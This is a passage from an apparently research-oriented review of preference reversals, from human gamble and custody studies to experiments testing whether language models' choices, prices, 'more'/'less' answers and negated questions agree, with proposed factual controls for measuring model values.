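A larger θ gives more weight to probability. If we ignore the small losses in the pair above, the long shot is worth 5.28 and the safer bet 3.96 when θ = 1. When θ = 1.5, the long shot is worth 3.03 and the safer bet 3.94. The safer bet becomes worth more once θ passes about 1.26. Anyone whose θ is above 1.26 when choosing and below it when pricing will therefore choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, without any noise or intransitivity.

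Scale compatibility is one of two ideas that explain why θ should vary. It is the tendency to give a feature more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so people give the prize more weight when setting a price. This is related to Shafir's compatibility between good features and choosing, but concerns units rather than good and bad features. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found the same effect with options that carried no risk. People usually chose a smaller, sooner payment over a larger, later one, but usually put a higher price on the later one.

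The other idea is the prominence effect, in which the most important feature counts for more in a choice than in a judgment about trade-offs. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes. One would cut annual casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Offered a choice, 67 percent took the programme with fewer casualties, which costs about $614,000 more for each additional casualty avoided. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. In this matching task, only 4 percent gave answers that implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

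Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data that contingent weighting could not explain and proposed that people keep the same values across tasks but combine them by different rules. For example, someone might multiply probability by prize in one task and add the two in another. This would reverse the ranking of the pair above, if we ignore the losses and measure each prize as a fraction of $20. Adding gives 0.99 + 0.20 = 1.19 for the safer bet and 0.33 + 0.80 = 1.13 for the long shot, so the safer bet ranks higher. Multiplying gives 0.20 and 0.26, so the long shot ranks higher.

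On the changing-rule account, a person whose preferences reverse has stable opinions about money and about chance, but the rule that turns those opinions into an answer changes. The same could be true of a language model. If so, a conflict between two of its answers would refute the claim that one ranking governs both, but would leave open whether something more basic is stable.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

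Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, a person asked to price a bet works out a price from whatever the question brings to mind instead of recalling a stored one, and a different question brings other things to mind. The students' accounts fit this well. One explained that he looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem."

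Plott proposed instead, in his discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but at first answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar. He argued that they need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their answers reflect what they want. There is also evidence for this view. In a study published in 1990, the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran the money pump on people who had reversed, and most stopped reversing after a few rounds. A single hypothetical question about an odd gamble is arguably a poor way to learn anyone's settled preferences.

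However, a person who keeps losing money because their prices and choices conflict learns to make them agree, and can do so by changing either one. Consistency after training therefore doesn't show that the person had a ranking beforehand. If people who started with different tasks ended up with the same ranking, that would be stronger evidence. The casino results also show that general gambling experience isn't enough to remove the inconsistency, though feedback on it might be.

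What would each view predict for a model asked which of two outcomes it prefers more and which it prefers less?

If preferences are constructed, a model's "more" and "less" answers should conflict only if the word "less" changes what the model attends to, and theories of construction differ on whether it should. Shafir's theory predicts a change, because bad features should count for more in the reject frame. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests otherwise. It proposes that the most prominent feature gets more weight in tasks whose goal is to tell options apart than in tasks whose goal is to make them equal. Both questions ask the respondent to tell two options apart, so prominence should affect them equally and the rankings should agree. Scale compatibility also gives no reason to expect a conflict, because the answer to each question is the name of an option. Large gaps between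 a model's choices and its prices are therefore weak evidence that its "more" and "less" answers conflict.

On the discovery view, mismatches between the two questions are early mistakes. They should shrink when the model reasons for longer or is shown its own inconsistency, and the answers to both questions should converge on one ranking. A researcher could test this by asking both questions in one conversation, showing the model any conflict between its answers and asking it to resolve it. Half of the conversations would begin with the "more" question and half with the "less" question. If the model has a ranking to discover, its final answer should be the same in both halves. If the final answer depends on which question came first, the model is probably just making its answers consistent rather than discovering a ranking. The researcher should also vary the order of the two questions when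 pointing out the conflict, since a model might favour whichever answer it saw last.

### The same gambles put to language models

In 2026, a preregistered experiment repeated the classic comparison on four language models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot. In some pairs the bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one bet was modestly better. Eight further pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as checks. Each model chose between the bets in one conversation and named a selling price for each bet in two others. The experiment asked every question 10 times in each of three prompt formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, producing 25,920 answers.

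Since the answers came from separate conversations, no single reply contradicted another directly. The analysis instead calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with randomly drawn prices. Let p be the share of choices that favour the safer bet, and q the chance that the safer bet has the higher price, with ties split evenly. Then

inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term covers the usual human pattern and the second its opposite. If a model chooses the safer bet 80 percent of the time and prices it higher 35 percent of the time, the total is 0.52 + 0.07, or 59 percent.

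Some of that total comes from pairing noisy answers at random. The smallest amount of disagreement that the two shares allow, however the answers are paired, is the gap between p and q, which is 45 percentage points in this example. The experiment reported this lower bound alongside the total. These are the averages for the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
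| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that answered at random would score 50 percent, so the total of 48.4 percent is not very informative alone. The direction of the reversals is more informative. Random answers would divide them equally between the two directions, but these models showed the human pattern about four times as often as its opposite. The models were also rarely inconsistent on the check pairs, so they could compare bets and prices when one bet was plainly better.

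Subtracting the reversal rate in one direction from the rate in the other gives a cleaner measure, p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. The models chose the safer bet 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher at the lowest reasoning setting, and 20 points more often at the highest. Sampling noise averages out of this difference but not out of the lower bound, which treats every gap as positive. With 10 answers per question, chance alone would produce a bound of roughly 15 points if both true shares were one half.

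Reasoning mostly made the answers less erratic. The part of the total above the lower bound fell from 14.2 points to 3.6, while the bound fell by only about a fifth. All four models became more consistent, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least.

These averages show that the two tasks gave different results in a consistent direction, but not how often the order of a pair reversed. Under the criterion of O'Donoghue and colleagues, a model that chooses the safer bet 95 percent of the time and prices it higher 55 percent of the time could have a single ranking and noisy prices, even though its lower bound would be 40 points. Measuring reversals would require counting the pairs for which p and q fall clearly on opposite sides of one half.

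The direction of the gap fits scale compatibility, since asking for a dollar price may give the prize more weight. Models also seem to be cautious when they choose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models chose a gamble over a sure amount with the same expected value on only 11 to 38 percent of trials. The exception was GPT-4o mini, at 57 percent. The same study found an asymmetry between losses and gains when models rated single outcomes, but not when they made choices. The models may instead be reproducing a well-known pattern of preference reversals from their training data when they see familiar kinds of bets. Testing them on gambles with an unfamiliar structure would help rule this out.

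Plott would predict the improvement with reasoning. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a similar result by Tak and colleagues, in which models often violated the standard axioms of rational choice but complied much better when they used more reasoning. But a model that reasons at length can calculate the expected value of each bet and use it for both answers. Its answers would then agree because it applied the same textbook rule twice, which would tell us little about any preference it had beforehand. Most outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as a kayak or a new species in the Amazon, have no textbook rule, so it would be stronger evidence for his view if reasoning also made "more" and "less" answers about those outcomes agree.

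### When there is no preference to measure

Saying that respondents construct their preferences still assumes that they are weighing something. Political scientists have long called an answer a "non-attitude" when the respondent has no opinion and replies only because they were asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the human ratings used to train language models contain many non-attitudes.

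Their target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and developers train the model to produce replies that would score well. They looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In one dataset, a person rated an identical exchange of greetings, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated the harm of two requests for ways to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety system. The requests differed only in wording, but the person rated one at 100 and the other at 0.

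Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the material offered nothing to have a view about, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14 cases, someone gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and then a 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which the person has in mind. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

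Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. That figure is not the share of ratings that are non-attitudes, which the study doesn't estimate. The verdicts changed because the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points on average. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the rating scale, since a person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whatever they think. The result shows that the labels depend heavily on whose ratings are counted, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained models.

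The parallel with language models is close, because forced choice also requires them to answer whether or not they have a preference. A random utility model represents a 75 percent share as a weak preference, even if the share reflects the wording or order of the options.

Repeating the question, the usual way to detect a non-attitude, may not work on a language model, however. People without an opinion tend to give different answers on different days, but a model with no preference between two greetings might still name the same one nearly every time because some feature of the text makes that answer the most likely. Reversing the question could expose this habit. A researcher could include a few pairs like this, where neither option is preferable, and use the mismatch between answers to the original and reversed questions to judge how much of the mismatch on serious outcomes comes from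 the same habit.

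## Reversed questions that have a correct answer

If a model picks the kayak both when asked which outcome it prefers more and when asked which it prefers less, its preferences may depend on the question, or it may have trouble with the word "less". We can't tell which from the two answers, because we have no independent record of what the model prefers.

Tokyo has more people than Lisbon, so a model that names Tokyo as both the larger and the smaller city has made a mistake that has nothing to do with its values. The correct answer also shows which of the two questions the model got wrong. Factual reversals like this are worth examining before reversals about values because they show how much inconsistency can come from mishandling the question.

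Some inconsistency would appear even without a reversal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers, and their verdicts changed about 14 percent of the time on average. The verdicts never changed on many questions, but they split almost evenly on a few.

### Asking for the worse answer

Developers often use language models as judges to compare two answers to a question. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, tested what they call Goal-Reversed Prompting, in which they asked the judge which answer was worse and took the other as the winner.

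Song and colleagues used JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. The main test had 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge first wrote its own answer and then compared the two candidates with it. The "better" and "worse" prompts differed only in the stated goal and the verdict labels. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and they counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right answer both times.

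| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.71% | 66.23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.14% | 59.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00% | 66.00% |

These models date from 2024, and the gains are modest. Claude's six-point gain amounts to 21 pairs. But all three judges also improved on a second set of 270 pairs, by between 0.74 and 6.00 points. On the first set, they improved by 4 to 5 points with a much shorter prompt.

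The reject frame gave more accurate results here than the choose frame, which research on values usually treats as the standard. So when the two frames disagree about a model's values, we can't assume that the reject frame is the less accurate one.

Song and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that rejecting an answer is easier than endorsing one, because a single clear flaw is enough to identify the worse answer. The other is that developers train models to be agreeable, so judges endorse weak answers too readily, and asking for the worse answer counteracts this.

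Both hypotheses predict that judges will do better when asked for the worse answer, so the experiment can't separate them. Song and colleagues suggest testing pairs in which both answers are weak. They also report that the gains were largest in mathematics and reasoning, where flaws are easiest to verify, which would favour the flaw-finding hypothesis. Claude's results only partly fit this pattern. Its score rose by 16 points in mathematics, 7 in coding and only 4 in reasoning. GPT-4o's mathematics score fell slightly, and its largest gain was in general knowledge. The agreeableness hypothesis is also incomplete, because a judge that is equally generous to both answers will still rank them correctly. To cause errors, the generosity would have to favour the worse answer.

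The strict scoring also combines two kinds of improvement. A judge's score can rise because it is right more often, or because its verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. Here is a made-up example with 100 pairs:

| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes with order | Strict score | Accuracy of single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for "better" | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 70% |
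| Asked for "worse", less affected by order | 66 | 26 | 8 | 66% | 70% |
| Asked for "worse", more accurate | 66 | 14 | 20 | 66% | 76% |

Song and colleagues found that verdicts tended to agree across the two orders more often when they asked for the worse answer, but they acknowledge that they haven't isolated how much of the gain this explains. Consistent verdicts also aren't necessarily accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated the same responses three times. Llama 3 8B repeated its ratings exactly in 97.3 percent of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3 percent, but Llama's ratings correlated less well with human ratings than Qwen's did.

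The experiment has two more limitations as a test of whether the two frames agree. First, overall scores of 61.71 and 66.23 percent don't show how often GPT-4o reached the same result on the same pair. The two frames could have scored differently on as few as 5 percent of the pairs or as many as 72 percent. Second, a judge that rated answer A worse had to write the label "B>A". A judge that ignored the word "worse" and put the better answer first would write the same label and be marked correct, so a high score is weak evidence that the judge took the reversal into account.

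### Asking which answers are incorrect

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave models a question with several candidate answers and asked separately for the correct ones and the incorrect ones. The answers a model leaves off its "incorrect" list should be the ones it calls correct.

The mismatch is 1 minus F1, where F1 is twice the number of answers the two sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. On a scale of 0 to 100, identical sets score 0 and sets with nothing in common score 100. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose the largest whole number n for which 101n² is at most 10,000, from options running from 7 to 11. It correctly chose 9, but then listed 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect. That leaves 7 and 8, neither of which it had chosen, so the mismatch is 100.

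The experiments used 5,000 high-school mathematics problems (MATH), 2,985 college-level multiple-choice problems (MathQA), and 1,049 questions about which equation belongs in a passage from a scientific paper (EquInfer).

| Model | MATH | MathQA | EquInfer | Mean mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.69 | 38.60 | 42.65 | 39.98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.41 | 51.31 | 70.82 | 60.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.77 | 63.58 | 74.83 | 68.73 |
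| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.96 | 61.17 | 76.62 | 72.92 |
| Falcon 40B | 71.79 | 68.69 | 83.42 | 74.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.10 | 84.08 | 80.46 | 79.55 |

The averages barely changed when Ahn and Yin repeated the questions or replaced "correct" with "right". Incomplete lists raise the score as well as contradictions, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that a model contradicted itself on 60 percent of the questions. Suppose a model correctly chooses 9 and, when asked for the incorrect answers, names only 11. It hasn't contradicted itself, but four options remain, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4 and the mismatch is 60, about the same as Qwen2.5's average. Some of the open models also ignored the formatting instructions or stopped before giving a valid answer, which also raises the score.

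Because the questions have correct answers, Ahn and Yin could tell which framing led to more errors. Llama 3 8B did reasonably well when asked for correct answers and much worse when asked for incorrect ones. They attribute the drop to trouble with negation. Across the six models, the mean mismatch correlated at 0.67 with the error rate on CondaQA, a reading test about negation. This correlation is suggestive, but with only six models, two unrelated measures would correlate at least this strongly about one time in seven.

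Showing the step-by-step working behind each candidate answer reduced GPT-4's mismatch on the MATH problems. So did adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that the incorrect options are the ones that aren't correct. A study of values would benefit from a similar one-sentence reminder of what "less" means. If the reminder removes most of a mismatch, the model's preferences were probably not the cause.

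Comparing two options avoids the problem of incomplete lists, because ruling one out leaves only the other. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten models which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and how two events were ordered in time or by cause. They then negated the question and checked whether the answer reversed.

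When the models answered directly, the proportion of answers that reversed with the question ranged from 39.4 to 91.1 percent across models and tasks. DeepSeek's chat model was the most consistent, at 84.9 percent for summaries, 89.2 for documents and 91.1 for events. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. With it, GPT-3.5 improved slightly on summaries, from 65.8 to 68.4 percent, but fell from 83.4 to 67.5 percent on documents.

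The low figures partly reflect position bias, because Liu and colleagues scored each order separately and a model that always answers "A" would score zero.

### The pull of "more" and "less"

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested whether a comparative word in the prompt makes a model more likely to give that word as its answer. Each of their 300 scenarios gives amounts for two people, such as the hours each spends cleaning on different days. The model has to add up each person's amounts and say whether the second person's total is more than, equal to or less than the first person's.

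The researchers wrote 14 versions of each prompt. Some were neutral, and others contained the word "more", "less" or "equal". This cue word appeared at the beginning or end of the prompt, in a direct question or in a statement (for example, that Person A often spends more). In May 2025 they tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two small Qwen2.5 models.

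Each direction has its own error rate. The error rate for "more" is how often a model answers "more" in scenarios where that answer is incorrect, so a model that picks at random among the three answers would have an error rate of 33 percent.

Even without a cue word, most models leaned toward "more". When the prompt began with neutral wording, the error rate for "more" ranged from 26 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93 percent for the smaller Qwen model. Cue words usually increased errors in the direction they named. The models rarely answered "equal" by mistake after a neutral prompt, but the error rate for "equal" reached 94 percent when the prompt contained that word.

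Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't follow this pattern consistently. These are its error rates for "more":

| Wording | At the beginning of the prompt | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Direct question with "more" | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Direct question with "less" | 23.9% | 31.5% |
| Statement with "more" | 28.2% | 24.9% |
| Statement with "less" | 51.2% | 58.2% |

Direct questions with "more" produced fewer wrong "more" answers than neutral wording did, and statements with "less" produced the most. Claude may have used the statements as evidence, since it is reasonable to guess that Person B spent more if Person A often spends less. If so, the statements changed more than the wording of the question, and the direct questions are the cleaner test of the words themselves.

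*FramingQA* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with leading questions. Models answered 55 to 62 percent of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy was 70 to 90 percent when the wording pointed toward the right answer, and 48 to 62 percent when it pointed toward a wrong one.

Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot in the experiments of Shafiei and colleagues, where most error rates fell below 30 percent when models could reason freely before answering. The cue words influenced answers more when the models had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed data format. However, some of the recorded errors were true statements. A model might correctly work out that Person B spent more but, because the prompt emphasized "less", write that Person A spent less than Person B, which the scoring counted as a wrong "less". A study of values can avoid this confusion by asking for the name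 or letter of an option instead of a comparative word.

### What newer models do

Tests from 2026 show that current models can handle simple reversals very well and still fail when the negation takes another form. These tests use different tasks from the earlier ones, so they don't show how much better current models would score on the earlier tests.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. In one reformulation, "Is the ground wet?" became "Is the ground not wet?" The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered both versions correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time.

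Questions with stacked negations, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, were harder. GPT-5.4 answered every version correctly in half of the 50 groups of questions built around them with reasoning off, and in 94 percent with reasoning set to high. Telling it to think step by step did not change its overall consistency.

More reasoning also caused a new kind of error. On questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. The share of these question groups in which every answer was correct dropped from 92 to 20 percent. A forced choice between two options would rule out "Cannot be determined", but a model that would have given that answer might guess instead.

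The wording of a negation can affect models' answers more than its logic does. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, with reasoning off wherever possible. A typical prompt states that someone must be at a party and asks whether it is correct that they will probably be there. Negated versions of such questions used either a prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") or the word "not" ("not correct" or "not valid").

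| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |

As Hasan and colleagues point out, "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and a person who answers "yes" usually means that the statement is correct. Opus 4.7 answered "yes" 10 percent of the time to the "incorrect" and "invalid" questions and 66 percent of the time to the others, as we would expect if it read them this way. So the low scores don't necessarily show faulty logic, but they are a good reason to ask a model which option it prefers less rather than which one it does not prefer.

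Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are also disputable. If someone might be at the party, it doesn't follow that they will probably be there. The benchmark therefore uses "yes" as the correct answer when the question is whether it is false that they will probably be there. But a conclusion that doesn't follow can still be true, so "no" is a defensible answer.

This problem doesn't arise with conclusions that do follow. For these, negating the question lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 99 to 64 percent and Opus 4.7's from 89 to 76 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 67 to 71 percent. The wording "Does it not follow that...?" probably caused part of both drops, because it also sounds like a request for agreement.

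Models do worse on open-ended questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" After answering the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated one 52 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent of the time.

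These rates shouldn't be applied directly to comparisons of two outcomes. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. A comparison also gives the model both possible answers, so it doesn't have to come up with the alternative itself.

Still, one pattern could carry over to preference questions. Yoon and colleagues found that six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer to a negated question when they were more confident in that answer. Their analysis of activity inside several of these models suggests that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative of the same type, such as another city, but that the original survives if its support is strong enough. Guessing on hard questions would instead cause the most inconsistency where confidence is low. If a model's "more" and "less" answers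 conflict mainly on pairs where it has a strong favourite, researchers should therefore suspect a failure to process "less".

### Factual controls for a study of values

Such a failure can look exactly like a weaker preference. Suppose a model chooses x with probability P and reads "less" as "more" in a fraction m of its answers. It then rejects x with probability

P_reject(x) = (1 − m)(1 − P) + mP

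and the mismatch defined earlier is

E(x) = P + P_reject(x) − 1 = m(2P − 1)

With m = 0.1 and P = 0.8, the model rejects x 26 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. E is therefore 0.06, even though the model's values are the same in both frames.

Factual control pairs provide an estimate of m. If a model always names the larger city when asked which is larger, P is 1 and E equals m, so m is its error rate when asked which is smaller. The formula also works for a model that sometimes guesses. Half of its guesses are right and the other half have the same effect as misreading the question, so the error rate on the controls still predicts the mismatch.

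If the controls give m = 0.1 and a value pair has P = 0.8 and E = 0.20, misreading accounts for 0.06 of E and leaves 0.14 unexplained. Misreading can reverse the order of a pair only if m is above 0.5. Reversals in a model that passes nearly all its controls therefore need another explanation, if the model misreads value questions no more often than factual ones.

That condition is hard to guarantee, so the controls should resemble the value questions as closely as possible. Questions about city sizes test whether a model understands "smaller", but a model could understand "smaller" and still misinterpret "prefer less". A better control describes someone else's preferences. The prompt could state that Maria would rather receive a kayak than hear that global poverty has fallen, and then ask which she prefers less. The correct answer is the news about poverty, whatever the model prefers.

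This control uses the same outcomes and wording as the real question. In half of the controls, Maria's ranking should be the opposite of the model's own. If the model makes more errors on those, its own ranking is probably affecting its answers, so the error rate doesn't only measure how well it understands "less".

The controls also need a range of difficulty. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked small open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. In a version with lettered options, accuracy was about 80 percent when the quantities differed by a factor of less than 1.6 and 100 percent when they differed by a factor of 10 or more. Accuracy was lower for close quantities across the prompt wordings, which included "smaller" and "lighter".

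The controls should therefore include close comparisons, but close ones alone would miss the repeated confident answers that Yoon and colleagues found. The researcher can match the two sets by choosing factual pairs on which the model's answers to the "more" question are about as one-sided as they are on the value pairs.

The reasoning setting must also be the same for both sets, since it changed GPT-5.4's results so much. The number of extra questions is manageable. If the true error rate is 5 percent, about 475 independent answers to "less" questions would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. Those answers should come from several hundred different pairs, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes when given the same pair again.

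## Reversed questions about people and values

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 language models to pick one of two people, sometimes for something good and sometimes for something bad. These questions have no answer key, so we can only check whether a model's answers in the two frames are consistent.

### Promotions and layoffs

In 12 favourable scenarios, the person the model picked would get something most people want, such as a promotion, a mortgage, a place at an elite university or primary custody of a child. In 12 unfavourable ones, that person would face something like a layoff, an eviction, deportation or the blame for a failed project. Each time, the model read two documents, such as managers' assessments of two employees, one with a man's name and gender at the top and the other with a woman's. Rozado then repeated the question in a new conversation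 with the names and genders swapped and the documents in the same order, so each document belonged once to a man and once to a woman, and women came first as often as men.

The models picked women in 56.4 percent of nearly 24,000 favourable decisions and 48.7 percent of unfavourable ones. If the unfavourable decisions had mirrored the favourable ones, the second share would have been 43.6 percent. Women still did better than men in both frames, though only barely in the unfavourable one, so the preference weakened but did not reverse.

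In log-odds, women's advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.05, so the multiplier k, which compares the strength of a preference in the two frames, is about 0.2. The people in the 2021 replication of Shafir's experiments had a k of 0.43, so the models' preference weakened more than theirs. If we treat every decision as independent, the 5.1-point mismatch is about 11 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

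However, the scenarios differ between the frames, so this is not a pure reversal. Rozado used separate documents for each scenario, even for those that look like opposites, such as promotion and layoff, or asylum and deportation. An employee who misses a promotion still has a job, so a model could reasonably recommend against both promoting an employee and laying them off. Rozado asked only about awarding custody, so the experiment doesn't repeat Shafir's comparison between awarding and denying it.

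The difference in documents could explain the whole mismatch. Suppose a woman's label always adds 0.26 to a candidate's log-odds of being favoured. When two documents are equally strong, the woman wins about 56 percent of the time. If one document is strong enough to win 95 percent of the time without labels, the woman wins 96 percent of the time when she has the stronger document and 6 percent when she has the weaker one, for an average of 51 percent. In this example the models favour women equally strongly in both frames, yet the rate falls to the 51 percent that Rozado found in the unfavourable scenarios.

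The order effects fit this explanation. In the favourable scenarios, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2 percent of the time, but this advantage was much weaker or absent in the unfavourable ones. If the unfavourable documents made the decision easier, both the gender label and the order would matter less. A rule about gender alone, such as a trained reluctance to let gender affect punishments, wouldn't explain why the order effect weakened too.

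The differences between scenarios are also consistent with this. Models significantly preferred women in every favourable scenario except the two medical ones, about triage and an organ transplant, where the urgency of each case may give models a clear basis for deciding. The only unfavourable scenario with a significant difference was the relationship dispute, where models blamed men more often.

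Rozado released every prompt and answer, so someone could test this explanation. If the documents' contents determine more of the choices in the unfavourable scenarios, the models should choose the same document more often there after the labels are swapped. A preference for one position would have the same effect, because the documents stay in the same order, but that preference was weaker in the unfavourable scenarios.

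An earlier hiring experiment suggests that gender mostly acts as a tiebreaker. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, again with the names swapped. The models picked women 56.9 percent of the time. When they scored each CV on its own, from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible. Even a tiny difference in how good the candidates seem can decide a forced choice between CVs that are otherwise about equal.

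In the same experiment, adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after a name slightly raised that candidate's chance of getting the job. The pronouns may make the candidate seem better, or the extra text may only make the name more prominent. Asking which candidate to lay off, using the same two CVs, would help distinguish these explanations. The pronouns should lower the chance of a layoff if they make the candidate seem better, and raise it if they only make the name more prominent.

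### The custody problem put to models

In Shafir's custody problem, both questions are about the same two parents, which removes the difference in documents. At least two teams have given it to language models while repeating studies from *Many Labs 2*, where people showed a small effect opposite to Shafir's.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 of those studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of them, the model gave nearly the same answer every time to a central question, so the planned analysis was impossible. Of the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three, including the custody problem. Its effect there was d = 2.11, compared with 0.35 in Shafir's study and −0.13 in *Many Labs 2*. (Positive values are in Shafir's direction.)

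An effect of 2.11 is very large, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the order reversed. If d was computed from log-odds in the usual way, GPT-3.5 could have named the enriched parent 87 percent of the time in both frames, which would be a reversal. It could also have named that parent 99 percent of the time in one frame and 32 percent in the other, which would change only the strength of the preference.

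The confidence interval is more consistent with something like the second pattern. With 500 answers per frame, the interval would extend about 0.2 on either side of the estimate under the first pattern and about 0.5 under the second. The reported interval runs from 1.56 to 2.67, or about 0.55 on either side. This suggests that GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time in one of the frames, and probably favoured the same parent in both.

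Position bias could also have contributed. Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answers only in the six studies with nearly uniform answers, which did not include the custody problem. The reversal sometimes had drastic effects. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative 99.6 percent of the time with one order and as strongly liberal 99.3 percent of the time with the other. If GPT-3.5 also favored the answer position that held the enriched parent in the custody problem, it would name that parent too often in both frames, and the total would rise above 100 without any change in how it weighed good and bad features.

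Newer models gave the opposite result. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 answers per study from each of four models at several levels of randomness. For the custody problem, Llama 3 8B's effect was negative at every level, ranging from −0.42 to −1.04. Qwen 2 7B's effect was −0.16 at the standard level. Mistral 7B's was −4.66 at the standard level and −2.62 at a higher one.

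GPT-4o had no calculable effect at the two lower settings. At the standard setting, its effect was −15.73, with a p-value of 0.79. Statistical software can produce numbers like this when one of the possible answers never appears in one of the groups, because the log-odds are then infinite, so the result is not evidence of a huge effect.

A negative effect could mean that these models preferred the impoverished parent, but less strongly when rejecting, as accentuation predicts. The ratings that Shafir and Cheek collected in 2022 make this plausible, since people by then saw the impoverished parent's average features as clearly good. But a habit of answering with one letter could also produce a negative effect. For example, a model that always named the impoverished parent would give the enriched one a total of zero.

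The training data of all five models could also include both Shafir's paper and *Many Labs 2*. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) show in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that results on a famous problem can be misleading. They tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one task, Jev had to choose which is more likely, that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more likely than the first. Jev got the classic version right in all 500 attempts and an adapted version wrong in all 500.

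Jev's result doesn't prove that the other models had memorized the custody problem. GPT-3.5 failed to reproduce most of the original findings that Park and colleagues could analyse, so it wasn't simply repeating the literature. A test with new descriptions of the parents would still be better evidence of how a model chooses and rejects in general.

### Ranking from best to worst and from worst to best

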